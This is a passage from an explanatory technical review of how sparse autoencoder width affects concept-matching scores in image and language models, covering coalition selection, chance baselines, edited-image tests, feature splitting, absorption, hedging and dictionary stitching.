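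With F0.5 as the selection score, the algorithm picks B in the first round, giving the coalition an F1 of 0.67. C best fits the remaining photographs, 6 to 10, and adding it raises the F1 to 0.95. D covers photograph 10, the only one left, but its two false alarms would lower the F1 to 0.91, so the algorithm discards D and returns B and C. Combining B and C with AND would score zero because they never fire together.

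With F1 as the selection score, the first round picks A, at 0.73. Photographs 9 and 10 remain, and D fits them slightly better than C does, because the algorithm counts photographs 6 to 8, which A already covers, as negatives when it scores C. Under an OR, covering a photograph twice does no harm. Adding D would lower the F1 to 0.72, and the algorithm stops after one failed candidate, so it keeps A alone and never tries adding C, which would have raised the F1 to 0.78. An FBMP score can therefore understate what three latents could do together, and it may do so by different amounts at different widths if the overlap between latents changes.

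When F1 selects a coalition's members, the first is always the best single latent, and others join only if they raise the F1, so the coalition's raw score cannot be lower than the single latent's. Coalitions still beat single latents in all four designs after Klotz and colleagues subtracted the untrained SAE's score under the same rule. F0.5 usually selected the best coalitions.

### Where the curves peak

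The table describes how the corrected coalition score changes with width.

| SAE | CUB with CLIP | CUB with DINOv2 | COCO with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512, then falls | Peaks sharply at 512, then falls | Stays level or keeps rising at large widths |
| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256, then falls | Peaks at 256, falls sharply at 512, then partly recovers | Stays level or keeps rising at large widths |
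| TopK | Rises to 2,048, lower at 4,096 | Mostly rises up to 2,048 | Rises, then levels off around 512 to 1,024 |
| JumpReLU | Dips at 256, then rises to 4,096 | Rises to 4,096 | Rises, then levels off around 2,048 |

COCO with DINOv2 looks much the same as COCO with CLIP, except that the JumpReLU SAEs find almost nothing at 128 and 256 latents.

The JumpReLU SAEs trained on CLIP's bird vectors give the clearest evidence that the rule matters. As they widen, their coalition score rises until they reach 4,096 latents, but their single-latent score slowly falls. Both scores use the same dictionaries, photographs and labels, so the rule alone determines whether widening looks like a gain or a loss. Feature splitting would produce this pattern.

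Splitting explains the declines of BatchTopK and Matryoshka on CUB less convincingly. Both designs reconstruct unseen CUB photographs worse as they widen, which Klotz and colleagues attribute to overfitting. On COCO, where reconstruction keeps improving, neither design shows a clear peak followed by a decline. CUB has only 5,994 training photographs, according to *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). With 32 active latents per photograph, the average latent fires on about 1,500 of them in a dictionary of 128, but on only 47 in a dictionary of 4,096. Some latents in the wide dictionaries may therefore have learned chance patterns in the training photographs. Matryoshka's partial recovery on DINOv2 does not fit this explanation neatly.

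A fixed $K$ also limits the scores directly. If a latent fires on a share $f$ of photographs and an attribute is present in a share $\pi$, the latent's F1 cannot exceed

$$\frac{2\min(f,\pi)}{f+\pi}.$$

The average attribute is present in 32/312 of the photographs, or about 10%. The average latent fires on a share $32/M$, which shrinks as the dictionary widens. These are the highest possible scores for latents that fire at the average rate:

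| Width | Average firing rate | Maximum F1, one latent | Maximum F1, up to three latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 25% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 12.5% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 512 | 6.3% | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 3.1% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 2,048 | 1.6% | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| 4,096 | 0.8% | 0.14 | 0.37 |

By this arithmetic, single latents should match best near a width of 256 and coalitions between 512 and 1,024, close to where two of the designs peak. But firing rates don't fully explain the scores. At a width of 1,024, an average latent would fire as often as an average attribute occurs if $K$ were about 105. Klotz and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of that width with $K$ from 8 to 128. On CUB, the scores under every rule peaked at a $K$ of 16 or 32 and fell sharply above that. On COCO, they held steady up to 32 and then fell. Letting more latents fire apparently makes them less specific, which lowers the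 scores more than the higher ceiling raises them. Still, because of the ceilings, any good match for a common attribute in a wide dictionary must come from latents that fire far more often than average.

### Larger groups and other ways to choose them

Klotz and colleagues also let coalitions grow to 20 members on a TopK SAE trained on CLIP's bird vectors. Half of the 312 attributes ended up with five latents or fewer, and very few needed more than ten. A limit of three therefore cuts many coalitions short, but the later members add little, since the average corrected score levels off after three at widths of both 256 and 2,048. If the wide dictionaries scored badly because attributes had split into five or six pieces, a higher limit should have restored the score. The corrected score might not show all of that gain, because the untrained SAE's score may also rise with a higher limit.

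The way a group is chosen matters much more than its size. A naive rule ranks the latents by their individual F1 and combines the top $k$ with an OR. The highest-ranked latents often fire on the same photographs, so they add few new positives while their false alarms accumulate. These are the corrected scores for Matryoshka SAEs on COCO with groups of up to ten:

| Rule | 256 latents | 2,048 latents |
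|---|---|---|
| Naive top ten | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| FBMP, up to ten | 0.34 | 0.40 |

The wider dictionary scores twice as high as the narrow one under the naive rule, but less than a fifth higher under FBMP. Both rules can use up to ten latents, so most of the apparent doubling comes from how badly the naive rule handles the narrow dictionary.

Non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit, a matching method that takes the strength of each activation into account, was competitive with FBMP on COCO at small and moderate widths, but FBMP overtook it in the largest dictionaries. On CUB it scored close to zero, and its single-latent version did worse than an untrained SAE. The comparison favours FBMP somewhat, because the final score is an F1 on firings, which is close to what FBMP optimises.

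### What an untrained dictionary scores

Untrained TopK SAEs match more attributes as they get wider, for both collections, both image models and every rule tested. Because this baseline always rises, a trained SAE's raw score peaks at the same width as its corrected score or at a larger one. Where the corrected score declines slowly, as it does for JumpReLU with the single-latent rule, the raw score could even be flat.

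Research on clustering has met a similar problem. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015) found that a common measure of agreement between two groupings favours random groupings with more clusters, and that adjusting for chance reduces this bias. The usual adjustment does more than subtract. As *Normalised clustering accuracy* (2022) explains, it also divides by the room left above chance:

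$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{\text{maximum} - \text{chance}}.$$

Dividing by the difference between the maximum score and chance can reverse a conclusion about width. Suppose a narrow dictionary scores 0.50 against a chance level of 0.20, and a wide one scores 0.58 against 0.30. Subtracting chance alone gives 0.30 for the narrow dictionary and 0.28 for the wide one, a small loss. If the maximum score is 1, dividing these results by 0.80 and 0.70 gives 0.38 and 0.40, a small gain.

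Subtraction alone lowers the scores of wide dictionaries too much when their learned matches are good. If a trained latent detects an attribute with an F1 of 0.90, a random latent with an F1 of 0.30 would not have improved the match, but subtraction still takes off 0.30. If the chance level rises to 0.35 in a wider dictionary, the corrected score falls by 0.05 even though the match is just as good. Where most learned matches are weak, chance matches contribute more to the raw score, and subtraction is closer to fair.

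A correction for chance also depends on how chance is defined, as *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) points out for clusterings. SAEs with random weights are easy to beat. The partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues came much closer to trained ones on probing, and an untrained baseline doesn't show how much of the score left after correction such SAEs would also reach. The baseline that Klotz and colleagues plot by width is also a TopK SAE, so if it is used for JumpReLU too, the trained and untrained dictionaries may have different numbers of active latents.

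Other metrics perform poorly even against the easy baseline. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. Their matching scores were clearly lower for both baselines, but the monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other, barely changed. A measure of whether the SAE preserves which images are neighbours was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

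*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 27 combinations of SAE design, image model and photograph collection. The monosemanticity score did not correlate with a score for how well a language model's explanation predicts a latent's activity, and neither correlated strongly with any standard metric. However, an unusually high share of latents, about half, were active at once in the ReLU SAEs, so the result may not carry over to sparser dictionaries.

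### Testing the matches on edited photographs

Klotz and colleagues wanted to separate latents for an attribute from latents for a species that usually has it, so they used an image-editing model to change one attribute of a bird while keeping its identity, pose and background. Their synCUB collection has 2,933 pairs of original and edited images and covers 43 attributes. The COCO counterpart, synCOCO, has 2,534 pairs in which the model removed one kind of object from a scene.

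The editing often failed. People checked every pair before it went into synCOCO and rejected 36% of those that an automatic classifier had passed. For synCUB, they checked only the pairs the classifier flagged. A blind recheck of unflagged bird pairs rejected 10.7%, so roughly one in ten of the pairs nobody inspected may be faulty.

The TAPAScore is higher when coalitions switch on or off with their attribute. Its maximum is 2 on synCUB, where each edit replaces one attribute with another, and 1 on synCOCO, where edits only remove objects. An untrained SAE scores near zero on both.

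On CUB with CLIP, the TAPAScores of BatchTopK and Matryoshka follow their matching scores closely. TopK's matching score keeps rising up to 2,048 latents, but its TAPAScore peaks early and then falls sharply. JumpReLU's TAPAScore stays roughly level for coalitions but declines for single latents once the dictionary exceeds 512 latents.

On COCO with CLIP, matching and TAPAScore rise together up to a width of about 512 to 1,024. Above that, TAPAScore falls for BatchTopK and TopK, but matching does not. JumpReLU declines only at 4,096, and less than the others. Matryoshka keeps improving until 2,048, but its scores are lower overall.

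With DINOv2, the declines are milder, and Matryoshka's TAPAScore on CUB is highest at the largest widths. The choice of image model can therefore change whether the score rises or falls with width, even when the rule and the SAE design stay the same.

Klotz and colleagues conclude that the larger TopK dictionaries match the labels better without encoding the concepts in a causally valid way. Some of the divergence could have a simpler cause, because the two scores weigh errors differently. Let $R$ be the share of photographs with an attribute on which its coalition fires, and $q$ the share of photographs without it on which the coalition also fires. If edited photographs activate the latents as ordinary ones do, then adding the attribute raises the coalition's firing rate from $q$ to $R$, and removing it does the opposite. When the added and removed attributes have similar rates,

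$$\text{TAPAScore} \approx 2(R - q).$$

Precision does not appear in this formula. For an attribute present in 10% of photographs, widening a dictionary might have this effect:

| | Narrow dictionary | Wide dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Activation recall, $R$ | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Firing rate without the attribute, $q$ | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Expected TAPAScore | 0.89 | 0.74 |

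The F1 rises because false alarms become much rarer, while the TAPAScore falls because the coalition misses more positives. The wide dictionary's latents are no less genuine as detectors in this example. Comparing each TAPAScore with $2(R-q)$ on the original photographs would show how much of the decline this effect explains.

The rest may come from latents that detect species. CUB has about 30 training photographs of each species, and the average latent in a dictionary of 4,096 fires on 47 photographs, so a dictionary that wide can easily hold latents that each detect one or two species. Several of these latents together can match an attribute quite well, but they should keep firing when an edit changes a bird's breast but not its species.

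There is independent evidence that models use such shortcuts on these photographs. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers meant to identify a bird's species from predicted attributes. Some of the models predicted attributes of the body, wings and tail from the bird's head. In another design, covering the relevant part of the bird barely changed the attribute scores. These models were supervised, and their training labels gave every bird of a species the same attributes, which encourages the shortcut more than SAE training does.

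Klotz and colleagues also checked whether coalitions respond to edits that leave their attribute unchanged. On synCOCO, 12% of these coalitions switched on or off, and on synCUB 21% did. They consider these rates low, but on synCUB an edit to one part of a bird still changed about one in five verdicts on its other attributes. The TAPAScore counts switching on and switching off with opposite signs, so these changes should partly cancel, adding noise to the score more than inflating it.

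### When a better match predicts a worse response

Klotz and colleagues then correlated the matching scores with the TAPAScores across all designs and widths. On CUB the correlation was positive for every rule, stronger for coalitions than for single latents, and strongest for coalitions selected by F0.5. On COCO it was near zero for the coalition rules and negative for the single-latent rule. Someone who used single-latent F1 to pick an SAE for COCO would have tended to pick one that responds less reliably when an object disappears.

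Each correlation is based on only 24 dictionaries, from four designs at six widths, and doesn't isolate the effect of width. The negative value could arise because one score rises and the other falls as width grows beyond about 1,000 latents, or because some designs do better on one test and worse on the other. The curves for each design are better evidence, and they show that on COCO the matching score can rise without a rise in TAPAScore.

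Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate widths, FBMP with F0.5, and TAPAScore. Their advice on width fits most of their CLIP results, but it fits the Matryoshka SAEs on DINOv2's bird vectors less well. Which widths count as moderate also depends on the collection.

### Noisy labels and rare attributes

A perfect detector would not reach an F1 of 1 on CUB. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) notes that each photograph was labelled by a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert, and what one worker calls a red belly another may call rufous. Saralajew and colleagues found labels for body and tail on a photograph that shows only the bird's head. They also found that the labels of individual photographs matched the majority label for the species about 82% of the time. Some of the mismatches may not be errors, since birds of one species can differ and parts of a bird can be out of view, but counting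 only labels the workers were certain about raised the agreement only to 84%.

Even modest labeling noise considerably lowers the F1 a perfect detector can reach. If an attribute is truly visible in 10% of photographs, and workers miss a fifth of those and wrongly mark 2% of the rest, a perfect detector scores 0.81. This limit is the same at every width. But a wide dictionary has more latents that could match the labeling errors by chance, especially since the matching formula uses the same labels to select and score each coalition.

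The labels can also make a useful latent score badly. One coalition that Klotz and colleagues matched to orange upperparts fired most strongly on birds with orange underparts. It responded to the colour but not its location, so three of its four strongest activations counted as errors under the labels. For the striped breast concept, one of the four strongest activations was on a bird that visibly had stripes but lacked the label.

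Rare attributes cause a different problem. A 256-latent TopK SAE had no good match for purple underparts, and none of the four photographs that most activated the chosen coalition showed them. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples. *Concept Bottleneck Models* avoids many such cases by keeping only attributes typical of at least ten species, which leaves 112 of the 312. Klotz and colleagues keep all 312 and weight them equally in the mean.

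*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that a classifier with no information maximizes its expected F1 by predicting that every example is positive. For a rare label, that F1 is still close to zero, so chance adds little to the score on rare attributes. An attribute that neither the trained nor the untrained SAE can match adds almost nothing to the corrected score at any width. A list with many such attributes therefore flattens the curve of corrected score against width, even if scores on the common attributes change a lot.

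Adding latents may not be enough to recover rare features. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features with very unequal frequencies and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents, one per feature. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none. Rarity therefore hinders recovery, and the SAE design can too.

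### Image dictionaries with more data

The widest dictionary in the comparison is small by the standards of language models, and on CUB it has fewer than two training photographs per latent. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trained dictionaries of up to 12,288 latents on about 1.2 million photographs, or roughly 100 per latent. They probed their widest dictionaries on six image classification tasks, using the area under the precision-recall curve as the score. These are some of the results for CLIP:

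| Dictionary | One latent | Five latents |
|---|---|---|
| ConSDL | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| ReLU | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| TopK | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Matryoshka | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| iSAE | 0.24 | 0.50 |

ConSDL, the paper's own method, replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input. The iSAE, another recent design, does far worse than Matryoshka when the rule allows one latent, but better when it allows five. So the number of latents a rule allows can still change which dictionary looks best at this width.

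Choi and colleagues also compared individual latents between dictionaries of 3,072 and 12,288 latents. One ConSDL latent for golden retrievers corresponded to six in the wider dictionary, for features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. The ReLU and TopK SAEs had almost the same retriever latent at both widths, with cosine similarities of 0.99 and 0.98. This example was hand-picked, and L0 rose with width from about 32 to about 128. But across two image models and two language models, ConSDL latents were more likely than ReLU or TopK latents to have several counterparts in the wider dictionary. Retriever fur and tails can appear in the same picture, and the six latents fire on partly overlapping sets of photographs. A single-latent rule may therefore lose less from this kind of split than from a split into mutually exclusive breeds.

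## When do wider dictionaries gain concepts?

A wide dictionary gains little on first letters, because a 4k SAE already has a fairly complete latent for most of them. Wider dictionaries gain much more on names of particular things, such as cities and chemical elements. Some evidence for this comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model.

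Many latents in the wider dictionaries were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. From the narrowest dictionary to the widest, the dead share was 2%, 35% and 65%, which leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live latents. Width grew 32-fold, but the number of live latents, the only ones that could match anything, grew only 11-fold.

### Looking for names in Claude 3 Sonnet

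To test for a concept, Templeton and colleagues gave the language model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents fired on the last token. They had Claude 3 Sonnet explain what each of the five strongest latents responds to. A person then checked whether any explanation named the concept, or some part of it, as the latent's main subject. An explanation that said "especially" Feynman only just qualified, while one that gave him as one example of a mid-century physicist did not.

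Wider dictionaries covered more concepts, but even the widest missed some that the model knew. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, yet the 34M dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

This rule doesn't penalize splitting, because a latent for part of a concept is enough. One San Francisco latent in the 1M dictionary corresponds to two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M dictionary. If those eleven divided the mentions of San Francisco equally and without overlap, the best of them would have an F1 of 0.17. That would count as a loss under a single-latent F1 rule, but the human judge could accept any of the eleven. The rule also tests only one prompt per concept, so it doesn't show how many other mentions a latent misses. It does limit the role of chance, because the judge reads five explanations regardless of the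 dictionary's width.

### How rare a concept can be

Templeton and colleagues found that whether a name had a latent depended closely on how often the name occurs in text. They tested elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 single-word names in each group. They estimated each name's frequency by searching a stand-in for the training text, a method that overcounts names with a second meaning, such as "lead". Common names almost always had a latent, and wider dictionaries had latents for rarer names.

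The frequency at which a name had an even chance of a latent was similar in all four groups. If a name makes up a share $f$ of the tokens and the dictionary has $A$ live latents, the even chance comes at

$$f \cdot A \approx 1,$$

or, more exactly, at a value slightly below 1. When Templeton and colleagues plotted the chance of a latent against $f \cdot A$, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. The values of $f \cdot A$ for three invented names show how to use the relation:

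| The name occurs once in | 1M dictionary | 4M dictionary | 34M dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 10 | 27 | 117 |
| 10 million tokens | 0.10 | 0.27 | 1.2 |
| 1 billion tokens | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.012 |

The most common of these names should have a latent in every dictionary. The middle one probably lacks a latent in the two narrower dictionaries and has a slightly better than even chance of having one in the widest. The rarest would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. If 65% of the latents died, as they did in the 34M dictionary, that dictionary would need almost three billion latents in total.

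The count of live latents is uncertain for rare concepts. A latent that fires once per 11.7 million tokens has a 43% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million and so being counted as dead. It is also unclear whether the SAEs' training text or the language model's sets the threshold, because the two are very similar.

A concept without its own latent may still be present in the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and a latent for places in New York state would together identify New York City. A matching rule that combines latents with an AND could find this concept, but a rule that considers only one latent at a time could not.

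### Stitching two dictionaries together

Some latents in a wide SAE represent things that a narrow SAE misses, and others divide up what the narrow SAE already represents. Leask and colleagues separate the two with a method called stitching, in which they insert latents from a wide SAE into a narrow one and measure the change in reconstruction error. To avoid testing every combination, they first sort the wide SAE's latents by decoder direction. A latent is "novel" if its cosine similarity with every latent in the narrow SAE is below their usual threshold (0.7 for GPT-2, 0.4 for Gemma Scope), and a "reconstruction" latent otherwise.

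An earlier write-up by Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the counts for GPT-2 small. They added each latent of the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent SAE, one at a time:

| | Adding the latent lowers the error | Adding the latent raises the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 |

The cosine threshold correctly predicts the effect on the error for 80% of the latents. It labels 657 latents as novel, but 909 improve the narrow SAE, so even the number of new latents depends on the rule. Bussmann and Leask call their threshold somewhat arbitrary. Retraining can't explain most of the novelty. In a control that compared two SAEs with 3,072 latents each, about 6% of latents had no counterpart at the same cutoff, while 43% of the wider SAE's latents had none in the narrow SAE.

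One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". The closest latents in the narrow SAE respond to words such as "suggest" and "surely", and none has a cosine similarity above 0.36. The reconstruction errors show what the narrow SAE lacks:

| | "Make sure" latent inactive | "Make sure" latent active | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 latents | 2.23 | 2.52 | 0.29 |
| 768 latents | 2.70 | 3.29 | 0.59 |

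The narrow SAE is worse everywhere, but its disadvantage grows from 0.48 to 0.77 on text where this latent fires. Leask and colleagues found a similar pattern on average across all 657 novel latents.

Adding all the novel latents lowers the narrow SAE's error by almost 10%. The full 1,536-latent SAE's error is 18% lower than the narrow SAE's, so the novel latents account for roughly half the gap. Reconstruction latents usually have to replace their counterparts in the narrow SAE, because adding them alongside those counterparts would duplicate information. Swapping them in lowers L0 on average, because the wide SAE can represent the same information with fewer active latents.

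Stitching can also widen a dictionary without losing matches, because the old latents can stay unchanged. Bussmann and Leask built such dictionaries by adding novel latents from successively wider SAEs and retraining only the decoder. One with 40,214 latents reconstructs the activations better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. However, the stitched dictionaries have a much higher L0. One with 10,485 latents has about 110 active at a time, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288. Bussmann and Leask did not test the stitched dictionaries on labelled concepts, so it is unclear whether the new latents would match many of them.

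### New latents and listed concepts

A novel latent raises concept recall only if its concept is on the list. A latent for "make sure", for example, doesn't raise recall on a list of professions, first letters or bird attributes. Splitting can also raise recall, by giving a listed concept its first good match. In GPT-2 small, the 768-latent SAE has one latent for the days of the week, while the 49,152-latent SAE has separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on. According to Bussmann and Leask, the direction of the broad latent seems close to the mean of the separate ones.

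Suppose the seven days are equally common and every latent is a perfect detector. The broad latent has an F1 of 1 for "names a day" and 0.25 for "Monday", because only a seventh of its firings are on "Monday". The Monday latent has an F1 of 1 for "Monday" and 0.25 for "names a day". After the split, a list of known concepts therefore loses one broad concept and gains up to seven specific ones.

Wide dictionaries can also merge concepts that a narrow one keeps apart. In an illustration from Leask and colleagues, the inputs are circles, squares and triangles in red, green or blue. A narrow SAE has six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and two of them fire on every input. A wide SAE has nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Only one has to fire, which lowers the sparsity penalty. If the nine combinations are equally common, the number of matches at an F1 cutoff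 of 0.7 depends on the list:

| List and rule | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 colours and 3 shapes, best latent | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 9 coloured shapes, best latent | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| All 15 concepts, best latent | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| All 15 concepts, OR of up to three latents | 6 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input, so the nine-latent dictionary has learned no more about colour or shape than the six-latent one. It scores higher on the full list because the list has more combinations than simple properties. If the matching rule allowed an AND of two latents, the six-latent dictionary would match all 15 concepts.

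Composed latents also make novel and reconstruction latents harder to tell apart. A latent that adds $k$ orthogonal directions of equal length has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with each of them. At a threshold of 0.7, "blue square" is a reconstruction latent, since its cosine is 0.71 with both "blue" and "square". A latent for "large blue square" would have a cosine of only 0.58 with each part, so it would count as novel even if the narrow SAE had all three parts. Adding it should then raise the error, because the narrow SAE already reconstructs those parts. Only 29 of the 657 novel latents raised the error, so probably few of them are of this kind.

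Leask and colleagues looked for composition in real latents by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of their 49,152-latent GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE describes each direction as a sum of about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. The Albert Einstein latent includes meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The rugby latent includes one for words starting with R. A latent for a specific word can therefore include a component for its first letter, which is also how absorption removes words from a general letter latent.

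Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resemble the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar width. But the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. If the list of known concepts includes "Albert Einstein", a latent that fires only on Einstein is a correct match, even if its direction can be divided into parts.

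### Easier descriptions without more coverage

Specific latents tend to be easier to describe, so a wide dictionary can get better explanation-based scores without matching more of the known concepts on a list. Gao and colleagues tested this with explanations made of short token patterns. They used an improved version of Neuron to Graph, which starts from up to 16 random passages that activate a latent. For each passage, it finds the shortest ending that still activates the latent at at least half its original strength, then replaces the tokens that don't matter with wildcards. They measured recall, the share of the latent's firings that the patterns match, on a second set of up to 16 activating passages. Precision is the share of pattern matches on which the latent fires.

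The results vary widely between latents. One has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. Latents were generally easiest to explain in autoencoders with many latents in total and few active at once. The exception is a narrow dictionary with a very high L0, whose latents fire on so much text that almost any pattern describes them.

The procedure itself favours specific latents. If a latent fires on $q$ equally common words, patterns built from 16 random examples cover on average

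$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{q}\right)^{16}$$

of its firings. That is 100% for a latent that fires on one word, 92% for seven words and 15% for a hundred. Suppose a latent for a hundred animal names splits into a hundred latents, one per name. The recall of the explanations rises from 15% to 100%, while the F1 of the best latent for "animal" falls to 0.02.

Explanations in ordinary English can describe a category such as "animals", but they can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues warn that this problem becomes more severe as autoencoders grow and their latents become more specific. A score that mostly rewards recall will not penalise overly broad explanations, because recall can stay high while precision gets worse.

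The automated interpretability score in SAEBench tests precision only weakly, because the random passages that Karvonen and colleagues show the judge are rarely near misses. For example, if the latent for dogs doesn't fire on Labradors because another latent has absorbed them, the description "dogs" is wrong only for passages about Labradors, and ten random passages will almost never include one.

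The score is also computed without a concept list, so a dictionary with a thousand separate latents for Monday could get a perfect score. Adding latents for fifty new cities could lower the score if the dictionary also gained many latents that are hard to describe. A rise in the score with width would show that the typical latent had become more predictable, but not that the dictionary covered more concepts.

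### When the true features are known

With artificial data, a researcher can compare the width of the dictionary with the number of features it should recover. *SynthSAEBench* recommends SAEs with 4,096 latents for data with 16,384 features, on the grounds that real SAEs always have fewer latents than a language model has features. Its score for recovered directions measures the quality of the latents by averaging over one-to-one pairs of latents and features. An SAE with 4,096 latents has only 4,096 pairs, so it could get a perfect score even though its concept recall over the full list of features could be no higher than 25%.

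Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied SAEs with fewer latents than the data has features. In their smallest experiment, the data contain two orthogonal features and the SAE has one latent. When the features occur independently, the latent learns the more common one correctly. When the second feature occurs only together with the first, the latent mixes in some of the second, at about a quarter of the strength. This mixing, which they call hedging, occurs because reconstructing both features imperfectly gives a lower reconstruction error than ignoring one.

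With a second latent, the same data would produce absorption, as in the earlier toy model, where the child also accompanied the parent a fifth of the time. These scores follow from the directions and firing patterns:

| | One latent | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| Best F1, parent | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Best F1, child | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Best decoder cosine, parent | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Best decoder cosine, child | 0.24 | 0.71 |

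At a cutoff of 0.9, each rule finds one of the two features at each width, so concept recall is flat. The feature found under the F1 rule changes from the parent to the child as the dictionary widens, while the cosine rule finds the parent at both widths. If the features are correlated but either can occur alone, the SAE with two latents recovers both, so widening adds one feature without losing the other.

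To measure hedging in a real language model, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. They added 64 latents to each, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. The old latents should move this way if they had encoded part of a feature that now has its own latent. The movement was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it did not reach zero at any width. Some of this difference may come from the design, since 64 latents add 50% to the narrowest dictionary and only 0.1% to the widest. Still, the result suggests that very narrow dictionaries are not a safe way to avoid absorption, because their latents mix features. Widening these dictionaries can make existing matches cleaner as well as add new ones.

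Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained SAEs with half, the same and twice as many latents as there were features. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, about eight of them active at a time, and some child features could occur only with their parents. A feature counted as matched if it had its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95. These are averages over 20 training runs at each of two widths, with the same data and sparsity penalty:

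| | 256 latents | 512 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of features matched at 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.036 |
| Features with a best cosine of at least 0.90 | 15.4 | 34.3 |
| Median best cosine | 0.57 | 0.71 |

Doubling the width raises the number of matched features from less than one to about nine at the strict cutoff, but only doubles it at a cutoff of 0.90. Chance explains little of the rise in the median, because the value given by the formula for random directions increases only from 0.42 to 0.44 between these widths.

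Even the wide SAEs missed most features, although their reconstruction was nearly perfect. Plascencia repeated the experiment with a faster optimiser in 3,300 runs, covering every combination of width, sparsity penalty and share of child features. No run recovered all the features, and the highest average recovery at any setting was 4.6%, with 512 latents. The latents were active far more often than the true features. These are all ReLU SAEs, and the data have many features packed into few dimensions, so the low scores may not carry over to other SAEs. But they show that having enough latents for every feature doesn't guarantee a match.

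A few of the 512-latent runs also had two latents close to the same feature, which never happened in the main 256-latent runs. Plascencia calls this a split, but the two latents are near-duplicates, so neither has to be more specific than the feature. A duplicate wastes a latent but doesn't lower the feature's best cosine.

Spare latents do more harm when they represent combinations of features. Suppose several independent features each occur in 20% of inputs, and a wide SAE adds a latent for one pair. If the two original latents stop firing when the pair occurs, each keeps an activation recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89. If the SAE instead adds latents for a feature's combinations with three others, the original latent fires only when the feature occurs without any of the three. Its activation recall is then 0.51 and its F1 is 0.68. Under a single-latent rule, a dictionary with more latents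 than there are features can therefore lose concepts that have no subtypes.

### Which concepts gain and which are at risk

A concept is likely to gain a match if it is specific and too rare to have a latent in the narrow dictionary, but common enough to get one in the wide dictionary. Borough names and chemical elements are examples. Extra width helps less if the training data contain too few examples of the concept, as with birds with purple underparts. A concept is at risk of losing its match if it is broad, frequent and made up of many subtypes that could each have a latent.

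The frequency relation roughly indicates when the risk begins. A broad concept might cover 1,000 equally common words, each occurring once in a million tokens. With 100,000 live latents, $f \cdot A$ is 0.1 for each word, so most words have no latent of their own and the broad latent has to cover them. With 10 million, it is 10, and nearly every word should have its own latent. At an F1 cutoff of 0.7, the broad concept is lost once the word latents have absorbed 46% of its examples. The broad concept is therefore at risk at about the same width at which the individual words become easy to find.

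If the relation also holds for Gemma 2 2B, a 4k SAE has latents mainly for words that occur at least once in 4,000 tokens, and a 65k SAE for words that occur at least once in 65,000. Many more words pass the second threshold, which is consistent with the fall in mean first-letter F1 from 0.68 to 0.39 between those widths. This is only suggestive, because Templeton and colleagues measured the relation on names in a different model, and the first-letter latent can still fire on a word that has its own latent.

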